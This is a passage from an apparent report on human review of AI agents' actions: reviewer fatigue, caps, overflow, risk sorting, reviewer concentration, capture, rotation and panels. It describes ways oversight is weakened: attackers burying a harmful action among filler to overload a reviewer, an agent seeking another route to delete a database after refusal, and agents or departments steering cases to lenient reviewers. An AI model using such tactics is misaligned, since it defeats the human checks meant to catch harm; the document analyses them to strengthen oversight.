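The order of the cases matters too. If the guard escalated all 100 actions but put the 40 riskiest first, the expected number of misses would be about 1.2, slightly fewer than if it never sent the other 60. In this model, harmless cases increase misses only when they come before harmful ones. Software can't sort a whole day's cases without making agents wait until the day ends, but it can put the riskiest waiting cases first.

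The model also implies that someone who deliberately overloads a reviewer can weaken the review, which Turan confirms in simulation.

### What the model assumes

Turan states that the fatigue curve is assumed and not fitted to data from people. It doesn't account for recovery from rest, since a reviewer's load only goes up. If a break after every 25 cases fully restored the reviewer in the example, the reviewer would miss none of the harmful actions even if all 100 actions were escalated, and there would be no reason to escalate fewer.

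The curve also starts at perfect reliability, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous prompts early in a session, which is lower than the reliability Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer.

The labels are the judgments of one author, Turan, who marked 42 of the actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The simulation counts all but the safe actions as harmful, so two-thirds of the actions count as harmful, compared with one case in 200 in our invoice queue. Much of the "harm" in the table therefore consists of actions that a careful reviewer might well have approved, such as discarding a programmer's unpublished work at the programmer's request.

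Of these deliberately difficult actions, 54 are ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguise what they do. Another 16 look alarming, though 12 of these are harmless. The three simulated reviewers whose overall agreement was 0.52 differed mainly in how much risk they tolerated. The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47). The majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74 percent of the actions, so using it instead would change about a quarter of the labels, which would also change the table's percentages.

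### The methods Turan builds on

Turan credits the ideas of a reviewer who tires and a limit on workload to two earlier methods, FALCON and DeCCaF. Both belong to learning to defer, a field in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. That person classifies cases rather than approving an agent's actions.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON. Its simulated expert becomes more accurate while warming up, reaches a peak, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In a test with everyday images, the expert's accuracy starts at 70 to 90 percent, peaks at 80 to 100 percent and declines towards a floor of 40 to 50 percent over a run of up to 200 images. The expert's workload rises by one for each image they classify, but not for images the AI handles. It resets to zero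 at the start of each run to represent a night's rest.

FALCON assigns each image to the AI or the expert based on the image and the expert's workload so far. It trains by trial and error, with a reward for every correct answer. Because sending an easy image to the expert makes later answers worse, FALCON learns to save the expert for the cases where they help most. Zhang and colleagues also set lower and upper limits on the expert's share of the work. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside these limits.

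The researchers compared FALCON with four methods that assume an expert never tires. They scored each method by roughly its average accuracy across all ways of dividing the work between expert and AI. On the everyday images, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best of the other methods scored 71.0. On two sets of microscope images and a set of photographs sorted by emotion, FALCON led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Its lead depended on how fast the expert tired. When the researchers trained every method for a single pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who barely tired and by 5.0 points with one whose accuracy fell from above 90 percent to below 50 percent within 80 images.

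No people took part in these tests. The closest they came to human data was a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls (calling back patients who needed more tests) fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still outperformed competing methods when Zhang and colleagues applied that curve to their simulated expert.

The radiologists' decline is much gentler than the one Turan assumes. If our reviewer's catch rate fell steadily from 78 to 66 percent over 100 cases, escalating all 100 actions in the example would miss about 2.8 harmful ones, escalating 40 would miss 3.2, and escalating 25 would miss 4.6. The inverted U would disappear, and escalating everything would be safest. Radiologists are highly trained, though, and people approving an agent's commands may tire faster or pay less attention from the start. Anyone using Turan's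 table to set an escalation rate would first need to find out how steep the decline is among their own reviewers.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method developed at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. DeCCaF treats capacity as a scheduling problem. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. Without limits, the best analyst could end up with every case. The limits can change from day to day without retraining, which matters when staff are away.

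Alves and colleagues tested this on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts. In the central scenarios, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 17 times as much as rejecting a genuine one. Across six scenarios with different costs and numbers of alerts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent. It clearly beat the main rival method in five of them, but in the sixth it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random.

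Analysts in DeCCaF do not tire, so they are as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. Someone has to supply the capacity for DeCCaF and the fatigue curve for FALCON, so a company cannot use either method to find out what its reviewers' capacity is.

### What a cap should count

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, risk level and period. It gives no numbers, and none of the research described here would justify a specific limit. If our company adopted Turan's middle value of 25 cases a shift, it would need 28 reviewers on duty instead of four to handle 700 cases in a seven-hour shift. With four, it could review 100 of the 7,000 actions its agents propose, or 1.4 percent.

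It would be better for a rate cap to count the separate decisions a reviewer has to make, or the estimated minutes a proper check takes, than to count cases. A case can be one command or a plan with 40 steps. If the cap counts cases, an agent that bundles ten changes into one request uses a tenth as much of the cap as it would with ten separate requests, but the reviewer has just as much work.

Turan and Zhang's group both treat every case as equally tiring, which Zhang's group lists as a limitation of its method. A company could instead weight each kind of case using timed reviews. A routine refund might count as one point, a payment to a new supplier as three, and a change to a supplier's bank details as five, with a cap of 60 points a shift. Risk levels are a poor substitute for these weights, because a large payment to a long-standing supplier may be high-risk but quick to check, while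 a small change to an agent's permissions can take an hour to understand.

Weights also matter for fairness. Alves and colleagues warn that if software sends the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's record will look worse. They suggest periodically giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts on similar cases and see whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

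The period a cap covers needs as much thought as its unit. Turan's formula doesn't include time, so it gives the same fatigue for 25 cases in an hour as for 25 in a week. DeCCaF uses batches, such as a working day, and Alves and colleagues point out that balancing someone's load over a month is different from balancing it every day. Even a daily cap would let a reviewer do nothing all morning and rush through 60 cases before the office closes. An hourly cap would prevent the rush, and a cap per shift would limit the total. A cap should probably also specify regular breaks, since these largely prevented the decline in Mackworth's experiment.

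A minimum caseload may be useful too. The Gradient Institute recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly to keep them engaged and in practice. A reviewer who sees two cases a week might never be tired but could easily forget what a normal invoice looks like.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests checking whether the cap is right by tracking how long requests wait, how many approvals each reviewer gives an hour, how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they reject one, and what share of planted errors they catch. Only the last of these measures detection directly.

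### What happens to the overflow

In Turan's model, an action either runs or goes to a reviewer, so protecting the reviewer means letting more actions run. Software with a cap can instead hold the actions it doesn't send to the reviewer. In the example where the guard escalates 25 actions, seven of them harmful, holding the other 75 would let no harmful action through, but 72 harmless ones would have to wait. What the company does with the overflow can therefore matter more than the exact cap.

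Letting cases wait works for short peaks. Suppose the cap lets a team clear 48 cases an hour. If 60 arrive in one hour and 36 in the next, the team clears the backlog by the end of the second hour. If 60 arrive every hour, the backlog grows all day, as it did with three reviewers in the staffing example, and managers will start asking for a higher cap.

Blocking means refusing any action that nobody has reviewed in time. Blocking works well for an unusual payment, since the agent can usually propose it again the next day. It works much less well for Sato's congested network, where doing nothing prolongs the disruption. A company would have to choose the default for each kind of action in advance, and should be very reluctant to treat a missing review as approval.

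Slowing the agents deals with the source of the overflow. Under the Gradient Institute's proposal, a system that exceeds its reviewers' capacity must introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. An advantage of delays and pauses is that they hold up the work of the team running the agents, so if one badly configured agent produces half of the cases, its owners have a reason to fix it. The proposal also limits how many sub-agents can run at once and how often they can call other software. These limits are meant to contain sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops, but they would also reduce how many cases a group of agents can generate.

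*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an agent's mandate, the legal instrument that defines what it may do, also govern how often it escalates cases. If the agent escalates too many, the software narrows its scope or requires a second approver. The design also allows a combined limit for a group of agents, because 50 agents that each stay within a limit of two cases an hour can still escalate 100 an hour in total.

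Narrowing an agent's scope and adding a second approver could both backfire. A narrower scope reduces the reviewer's load only if the software blocks actions outside it. If the software escalates them instead, the queue gets longer. A second approver may catch what a tired colleague misses, but doubles the work on each case when there are already too few reviewers. A second approver would help most if they came from outside the overloaded team. These rules are a proposal, and nobody has yet reported testing them on reviewers.

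Adding reviewers preserves both the agents' speed and the time spent on each case, but it takes preparation. Someone pulled in from another department at short notice may not know what to check. Newcomers are also difficult to match to cases by skill because they lack a record of past decisions. DeCCaF's experiments used a history of about 2,900 decisions for each analyst. Extra people help only if the software divides the cases among them, which an ordered list of contacts would not do.

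Staff can also deal with overflow informally, by raising the guard's threshold during a busy week so that more actions run without review. The queue shrinks immediately, and nothing visible goes wrong. A company with a cap therefore needs to control who can change the threshold as well as the cap.

### Asking people less often

The more ambitious solution is to design the work so that few cases need a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends sorting actions by risk, so that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review the rest. The actions for review are those that are novel, irreversible or high-impact, that affect the outside world, or that the system has little confidence about. At our company, a repeat payment of €90 to a long-standing supplier would go through automatically, while a person would review the €18,400 payment to a stranger.

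*Law at the Speed of AI* describes this as judgment written in advance. The responsible person decides beforehand which kinds of action to allow, and software applies that decision to each action. The paper compares this person to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The resulting trades can fairly be attributed to the investor. One person can govern far more actions this way than by approving them individually, and can make the decision when rested.

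In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but soon do a poor job. He compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms. Brandwine argues from experience and analogy and offers no measurements, but his view agrees with much of the research on fatigue.

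Amazon's alternative has three layers of rules: fixed guardrails that prohibit destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and a narrower policy for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs record what it did and for whom, and whoever deployed it remains responsible for the result. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end". Accountability gives employees a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it does not stop an irreversible mistake that the rules do not cover.

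Brandwine also describes a problem for any system that refuses actions. An agent upgrading a database can get stuck on deleting and recreating it, and when told that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to delete the database. Amazon got much better results by telling the agent why the action was forbidden. Without that explanation, the agent could respond to a refusal meant to spare the reviewer by making several new proposals.

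According to The Next Web, Google now has agents do routine security work while people supervise without approving every action. IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development, and warns that merely placing a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Both companies sell AI systems and benefit if customers accept fewer interruptions. That is a reason to ask for data, but it doesn't mean they are wrong.

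Despite its scepticism of routine approval, Amazon turned to human review after four serious incidents on its retail website in a single week, as *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes. It added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The added reviews are compatible with Brandwine's position if they are few and the reviewers have time to think.

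The main objection to sorting by risk is that no one sees the errors in the automated share. Our company's guard lets 900 actions an hour run without review. Suppose one in 2,000 of these is harmful, compared with one in 200 of those it escalates. Over eight hours, four harmful actions reach the reviewers and 3.6 run without review. Even perfect reviewers would stop only about half of the harm. A company that measured only its reviewers' catch rate would not know about the harmful actions that skipped review until the damage was discovered.

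How serious this is depends on how accurately the guard sorts actions. On Turan's test set, it sorted too poorly to decide many actions alone. A stronger language model only reduced the average error rate among the actions the guard allowed, across all its settings, from about 37 to 35 percent. A guard should do better on our company's easier workload, though ambiguous cases will probably remain hard to sort.

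Rules also miss cases their writers did not foresee. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an agent that prices goods in a way that misleads customers while respecting both a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners. It proposes adding a model that compares each action with a standard written in ordinary language and escalates doubtful ones. That would catch some of these cases but require more review. Turan notes that a sequence of actions can do harm even when each action looks safe. A guard that scores actions one at a time will let such a sequence run.

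The sorting rules can also get worse over time. *Law at the Speed of AI* anticipates software that learns from reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer consistently approves one kind of action, the software can propose a rule allowing it, and once the rule is approved, such actions no longer reach a person. Turan likewise suggests adjusting the guard's thresholds using its record of approvals and rejections. As with the coding tools discussed earlier, both ideas can turn careless approvals into standing permissions, but here reviewers would also stop seeing the cases that might reveal the mistake.

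A company can partly answer the objection by having people check a random sample of the actions that ran automatically. If each of our four reviewers used part of their capped load to check ten such actions a day, they would check 40 in total. If a faulty rule made one automated action in 50 harmful, careful reviewers would have about an 80 percent chance of finding an example within two days. Rare errors are much harder to rule out. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one automated action in 2,000 is harmful would take about 6,000 checks with no harmful result. That is 150 working days, and the agents will probably have changed by then.

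## Concentration of review, capture and rotation

Most of the staffing examples so far divided the work evenly among the reviewers on duty. In practice, a few reviewers often decide most of the cases, which worsens both fatigue and capture. A company can measure this imbalance from its logs, but it is much harder to tell whether the busiest reviewer still judges independently.

### How cases collect in a few hands

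Suppose our company's four reviewers share a queue that never empties, and the software gives the next case to whoever finishes first. Three of them take two minutes per case and the fourth takes 30 seconds. The fast reviewer clears 120 cases an hour and the others clear 30 each, so the fast reviewer decides 57 percent of the cases. He or she may be very good at the job or may be skipping the attachments. An ordered contact list like Sato's can concentrate the work further.

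Scarce expertise also concentrates review among a few people, but for a better reason, since a company wants the person who understands database permissions to review changes to them. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) studied ordinary code review and found that the top 20 percent of reviewers did 80 percent of the reviews. In the Rust programming language project, the top 20 percent did 84 percent.

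AI tools can increase the amount of code that needs review without adding experts to review it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as people typed. The study compared programming languages that Copilot supported with languages it did not. The least active contributors submitted 17.7 percent more pull requests. Core contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more code, and their own coding activity fell by 19 percent.

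Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce the experts' workload. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers handled about 10 percent more pull requests after their projects adopted Copilot's automated reviewer, and about 14 percent more comments on each one. People also submitted noticeably more pull requests in the first month, perhaps because they expected quicker feedback.

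Reviews also become concentrated among a few people when requesters can choose their approver. On GitHub, for example, the author of a change can often ask for a particular reviewer. Someone in a hurry will soon learn who approves quickly and who asks for supporting documents. Each choice has an innocent explanation, such as the reviewer being free or knowing the project, but together these choices send the most work to the most lenient reviewer. An agent that learned from approvals and could choose its reviewer might also come to prefer lenient ones.

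### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the top reviewer's share of all decisions. It ignores how the remaining reviewers divide their part, so economists who study market concentration often use the Herfindahl index instead. If reviewer *i* makes a share *s*ᵢ of the decisions, the index is

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ².

The inverse of the index, 1/*H*, is the effective number of reviewers, or the number of people who would produce the same index if they shared the work equally. For five reviewers with shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, *H* = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415, and the effective number is about 2.4.

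| Shares of decisions | Top share | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 57, 14, 14, 14% (the fast reviewer above) | 57% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5% | 60% | 0.415 | 2.4 |
| 60, 40% | 60% | 0.52 | 1.9 |

To check for exposure to capture, a company should calculate the index separately for each owner, meaning the person or team responsible for an agent, because a company-wide figure can hide the risk. Suppose five departments have equal caseloads, and a different reviewer handles all the cases from each. The effective number of reviewers is five across the company but one for each department, so a department that wants lenient treatment has to win over only one person.

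Measured concentration also depends on the period. If 12 people take turns as the only reviewer for a month each, the effective number is 12 over the year but one in any given month. Fatigue is best studied over a shift, and relationships over months or years. Small samples exaggerate concentration. When software assigns ten cases at random among five equally likely reviewers, the expected index is 0.28 instead of 0.20.

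These measures leave out the cases that nobody reviewed, and there may be many of them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests and 25 percent of their bug fixes had no review. The rate for people's changes was between 8 and 14 percent for every type of change.

No published study appears to report a top share or a Herfindahl index for a single pipeline that reviews AI-written code. The nearest figures come from the full dataset behind *Habituation at the Gate*, in which Yu and colleagues counted 16,895 reviews of agents' pull requests by 2,494 people. The 400 repeat reviewers, 16 percent of the total, made 68 percent of the reviews. Fifty-two of them made at least 50 reviews each, so about 2 percent of all reviewers made at least 15 percent of all reviews.

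Those counts pool many separate projects, so they can't show how concentrated review is within any one of them. Even if every project had a single reviewer, the pooled data could still show review spread across thousands of people.

Reviewers can also become overloaded when reviews don't become more concentrated among a few people. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

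### What an uneven split costs

Under Turan's assumed fatigue formula, splitting cases unevenly can increase the number of harmful ones that reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers, each with a capacity of 25 cases, receive 100 escalations between them, and ten are harmful and arrive at random points in the shift. If the reviewers take 50 cases each, their average chance of missing each harmful case is 13 percent, and together they miss about 1.3.

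If one reviewer takes 80 cases and the other takes 20, the busier reviewer's average chance of a miss rises to about 36 percent. That reviewer can expect to see eight harmful cases and miss about 2.8 of them. The other misses none but handles too few cases to offset those misses. The effective number of reviewers falls from 2 to about 1.5, and expected misses more than double.

With the radiologists' much gentler curve, reviewers miss 2.5 harmful cases under the even split and 2.6 under the uneven one, a difference that hardly justifies reorganising a team. The risk of capture may therefore be a better reason than fatigue to spread the work.

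Concentration also helps an attacker who hides a harmful action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious guard escalated 88 percent of 50 harmless filler actions to a single reviewer, which gave the attacker a 40 percent chance of getting the harmful action approved. If the software had split those 44 cases evenly between two reviewers, whoever received the harmful action would have handled only 22 others, and the chance of a miss would have been zero under the formula. Attackers who can choose their reviewer can still flood one person in a team that otherwise shares its work evenly.

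### Three routes to capture

Capture means that a reviewer's judgment comes to serve the interests, or share the assumptions, of those under review. It is separate from concentration, since a company's only reviewer may be completely independent, while five reviewers who split the work equally may all report to the manager whose agents they check. But concentration gives the same people more time to influence one another.

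The most obvious route to capture is material interest. Our invoice reviewer might receive a bonus for paying suppliers quickly, or might need the goods for their own project. Either gives them a reason to approve the invoice, even if no one offers a bribe. Anyone who reviews their own agent's actions has a mild version of the problem, because they want the task finished.

Organisational pressure affects reviewers who have nothing personal to gain from a particular case. At the company in He's study, the chief technology officer measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer, so a reviewer who held up a change lowered a colleague's figure. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed 2,590 developers at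 a large multinational, also lists productivity pressure among the causes of review burden.

Neither study shows that pressure changed anyone's verdict. The extra volume could explain the silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied. People may also have felt less need to comment because, by the end of the study, an AI reviewer had examined about 84 percent of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that such figures miss many defects, and they could not rule out a loss of quality.

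A reviewer can also gradually adopt other people's assumptions without noticing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes research on regulators who unwittingly come to think like an industry after long contact with it. Researchers call this cognitive capture. Our reviewer might ask the purchasing team several times why a delivery note is missing and get a plausible answer each time. After a year, the reviewer might consider a missing note normal and no longer ask.

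The agent's framing can have the same effect even if the reviewer and the agent's owner never have any contact. If every summary begins by classifying the payment as routine or unusual, the reviewer may start to sort payments the same way and stop looking for problems that fit neither category. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

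All of this is inference from other settings, since no published study seems to have tested for capture among the reviewers of AI agents.

### Telling capture from expertise

A reviewer who approves nearly everything from one department may be captured, or may know the department's suppliers well. The department may also run a better agent or send easier cases. Approval rates from an ordinary queue can't separate these explanations, because reviewers receive different cases.

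Assigning cases at random, as Alves and colleagues suggest for comparing analysts, removes that difference. Suppose our company assigns a random sample of cases from its purchasing and logistics departments and compares the reviewer who normally handles purchasing with the other reviewers. The figures are invented.

| Share of random cases approved | Purchasing | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing's regular reviewer | 96% | 84% |
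| All other reviewers | 88% | 85% |

The other reviewers approve purchasing's cases 3 percentage points more often, which suggests that its agent is slightly better or its cases slightly easier. The regular reviewer's gap is 12 points, so 9 points are specific to this reviewer and this department. If the regular reviewer judged 200 cases from each department and the others judged 800, the margin of error on those 9 points would be about 7 points either way, so a real difference is likely but its size is uncertain.

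Even a real difference doesn't prove capture, because the regular reviewer may recognise genuine suppliers whose invoices puzzle everyone else. An expert who approves more harmless payments should stop at least as many harmful ones as other reviewers do, whereas a captured reviewer approves more of both. The company has to find out whether the extra approvals were correct. If one case in 200 is harmful, the regular reviewer's sample from each department would contain only about one harmful case, far too few to tell. The company could instead have a well-informed outsider re-examine the disputed kinds of payment, or it could plant harmful cases.

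Comparing colleagues won't reveal an assumption they all share. If the whole team has accepted that delivery notes go missing, the regular reviewer won't stand out, and the company needs someone from outside the team to judge the same cases. To check for capture by the agent's framing, the company could give randomly chosen reviewers the documents without the agent's summary and see whether their decisions differ from those of reviewers who saw it.

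### Separating the roles

Separating roles removes some routes to capture without anyone having to detect it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a person who benefits from an agent's output should not approve it. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight. In our company, the purchasing manager would own the invoice agent, someone in finance would review its payments, and the reviewer's manager would not depend on purchasing's results.

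Software development often lacks this separation. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5 percent of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6 percent of merged human ones. A colleague may have reviewed some of these changes before they were merged, but *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 39.7 percent of agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's.

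Separation is difficult to verify because an account doesn't always represent a person. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code act through their operator's account, so a log can record an agent's comment as if a colleague had written it. A rule that requires a second person therefore works only if agents have their own identities, as Amazon's agents do.

Reviewers can also become authors of the work they are reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26 percent of human review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. A reviewer who tells the agent how to rewrite a function and then approves the result is partly approving their own idea, so the review isn't independent, even if it is efficient.

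Separation has drawbacks too. The person who asked for an action often knows best whether the agent understood the request, and someone in finance may not know whether the goods arrived. A sensible compromise is to have purchasing confirm that it ordered and received the goods, and have finance decide whether to pay. Small organisations may not have a second person to review requests. One of the five common patterns in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) is a single developer who both reviews the agent's code and contributes to it. Such a developer can at best ask an outsider to look at the riskiest changes.

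### Rotation and random assignment

Rotation limits how long a reviewer stays with the same work, and a company can rotate by person, agent or owner. Rotating by person moves someone out of reviewing for a time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, which would also help preserve skill. Rotating by agent moves the reviewer from the invoice agent to the refund agent, for example, which interrupts their exposure to one agent's framing. Rotating by owner interrupts their relationship with a department.

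Rotation can easily change the agent a reviewer checks without changing the people they deal with, or the other way round. If purchasing runs both the invoice agent and the refund agent, a reviewer who rotates between them still deals with the same manager. A reviewer who rotates between departments still reads the same style of summary every day if every department uses the same invoice agent. Rotation also does little to reduce organisational pressure, because the next reviewer works under the same targets.

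Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too large a share of agent reviews, and suggest a second inspection after a long run of approvals. Such a run is weak evidence of poor reviewing by itself. If one case in 200 is harmful on average, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37 percent chance of approving 200 in a row. Neither Yu's group nor Mitchell's tested rotation on reviewers.

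If each case is randomly assigned to one of five qualified reviewers with equal probability, a department that has won over one of them gets that reviewer only a fifth of the time. But if the department can withdraw a case and resubmit it for a new random assignment, three attempts give it a 49 percent chance of getting that reviewer at least once. The software must prevent this, which it can do by sending any resubmission to the original reviewer.

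Reviewers have to be drawn at random from people competent to judge the case, because a draw across the whole company would waste expertise. Work can be shared more evenly within such a group without making reviews less expert. One method in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* takes each candidate's workload into account when recommending a reviewer. It cut the share of reviews done by the top fifth of reviewers from 80 to 68 percent while keeping expertise at the same level. It also reduced the risk that knowledge of the code would leave with one person, whereas another method, WhoDo, greatly increased that risk.

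Rotation reduces the team's expertise, at least for a while. Our four reviewers clear 120 cases an hour when each case takes two minutes. If one of them is new and needs four minutes, the team clears 105, which is still enough for the 100 that arrive each hour. If two are new, it clears 90 and the backlog starts to grow, so the company should rotate people one at a time.

### What happened when auditors had to rotate

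Auditing has used compulsory rotation for decades. Like an agent's reviewer, a company's auditor checks work on behalf of others and may grow close to the people who produced it. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years and stay off that company's audit for another five.

In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential data from the US audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62 percent of them compulsory. If familiarity weakens judgment, audits should get worse as a partner approaches the fifth year and improve under the successor.

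On average, the researchers found no such decline and little sign of improvement after a handover. They looked at several indicators, including corrections to published accounts, signs of manipulated earnings and faults found by the regulator's inspectors. The only exception was announcements of corrections, which were more common in the two years after a change of partner. The later journal version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

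Rotation may still be useful despite this null result. Every partner in the study worked under the five-year limit, so the data contain no comparison with partners who stayed for 15 years. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. American auditors also face inspections and lawsuits, which may keep them careful whatever their relationship with a client. Some earlier studies of compulsory partner rotation found that audits got better, while others found that they got worse or stayed the same. Most of these studies were smaller or from other countries.

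The drawbacks were clearer. In the first year after a new partner took over, audits took more hours and earned lower fees, and the extra hours were greatest for less experienced partners. For large clients, firms seem to have had the new partner shadow the old one before the change. When a client switched to a different audit firm, inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit, and the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. The new firms may have both made more mistakes and noticed more problems.

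Some partners left before their five years were up, for no obvious reason such as retirement. Corrections and inspection findings were more common in the year before they left, which suggests that firms sometimes remove a partner after poor work. If a company rotates only the reviewers it is worried about, later improvement does not prove that rotation works, because those reviewers were already doing badly.

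The European Union went further and made banks, insurers and listed companies change their audit firm as well. According to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014), they must do so after ten years, or after up to 20 if they invite competing bids and 24 if several firms share the audit. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined the matters that European auditors single out in their reports as most important. Changing the firm appeared to bring a fresh perspective, while changing only the partner had limited effect, perhaps because partners hand over gradually within a firm that has standard methods. Differences in the reports don't necessarily mean the audits improved, but the finding suggests that an agent's reviewers may need to come from outside the team to see the agent's cases differently.

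ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* also concludes that the European reform made auditors more independent. Members of companies' audit committees credited rotation with better audits, and so did auditors, though to a lesser extent. These are the opinions of people directly involved, so they are weaker evidence than inspection results.

European lawmakers had also hoped that rotation would make a few large firms less dominant. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compares companies under the new rule with private companies, with companies in the United States and with companies in Italy, which had required rotation since 1975. It estimates that the reduction in concentration was "limited or absent". *EU audit reform* (Gorry, 2024) reports that the European Commission still found the main firms dominant in data from 2019 to 2021. A likely explanation, given in the ECMI study,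 is that the more complex a company was, the less likely smaller firms were to bid for its audit or win it.

The five-year period in these rules doesn't tell us how often to rotate reviewers of AI agents, because an auditor works on one set of accounts for months, while our invoice reviewer may see 200 cases from the same agent in a day. The result on concentration probably still applies. If only two people at our company can judge payments to new suppliers, rotation can't raise the effective number of reviewers above two. The company would have to train a third person before rotation could spread the work further.

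## Sending one case to a panel

Rotation and random assignment change who judges a case, but one person still decides it. A panel is several reviewers who judge the same case separately, so that one tired, careless or captured reviewer can't settle the outcome alone. A company using panels has to choose which cases to send to them, how many reviewers judge each case, who those reviewers are, whether they see one another's verdicts, and how to combine the verdicts into one decision.

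### Setting up a panel

Our company's guard escalates 100 cases an hour, so sending every case to a panel of three would take 300 reviews an hour. At two minutes each, that would keep ten people working without a break. The four reviewers on duty can do 120 reviews an hour. After reviewing every case once, they have time for 20 more reviews, enough to add two people to each of ten cases. Those ten should be the cases where a mistake would cost the most and couldn't be undone, such as a large payment to a new supplier or a change to a supplier's bank details.

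A large breast screening trial tested this kind of selection. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, an AI system decided which examinations needed two radiologists and which needed one. The trial included 105,915 women, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Its main measure was the number of cancers found between screening rounds, some of which screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. An earlier analysis, cited in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive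 and advanced breast cancers*, found that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from choosing the right cases for a second reader.

Adding people to a panel brings diminishing returns. If each reviewer independently catches 70 percent of harmful actions and any of them may block, two reviewers catch 91 percent, three catch 97.3 percent and four catch 99.2 percent. The third adds about six percentage points and the fourth less than two, but each takes as much time as the first. A panel of three also avoids ties if the company decides by majority.

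Panel members should be competent to judge the case and unlikely to make the same mistakes as one another. Three people from purchasing who have all come to accept missing delivery notes are little better than one. The company could draw one member from finance, one from purchasing and one from a team with no connection to the supplier, with none of them managing another. It could also have members consult different sources. For example, one might telephone the supplier while another checks the bank details against an earlier invoice.

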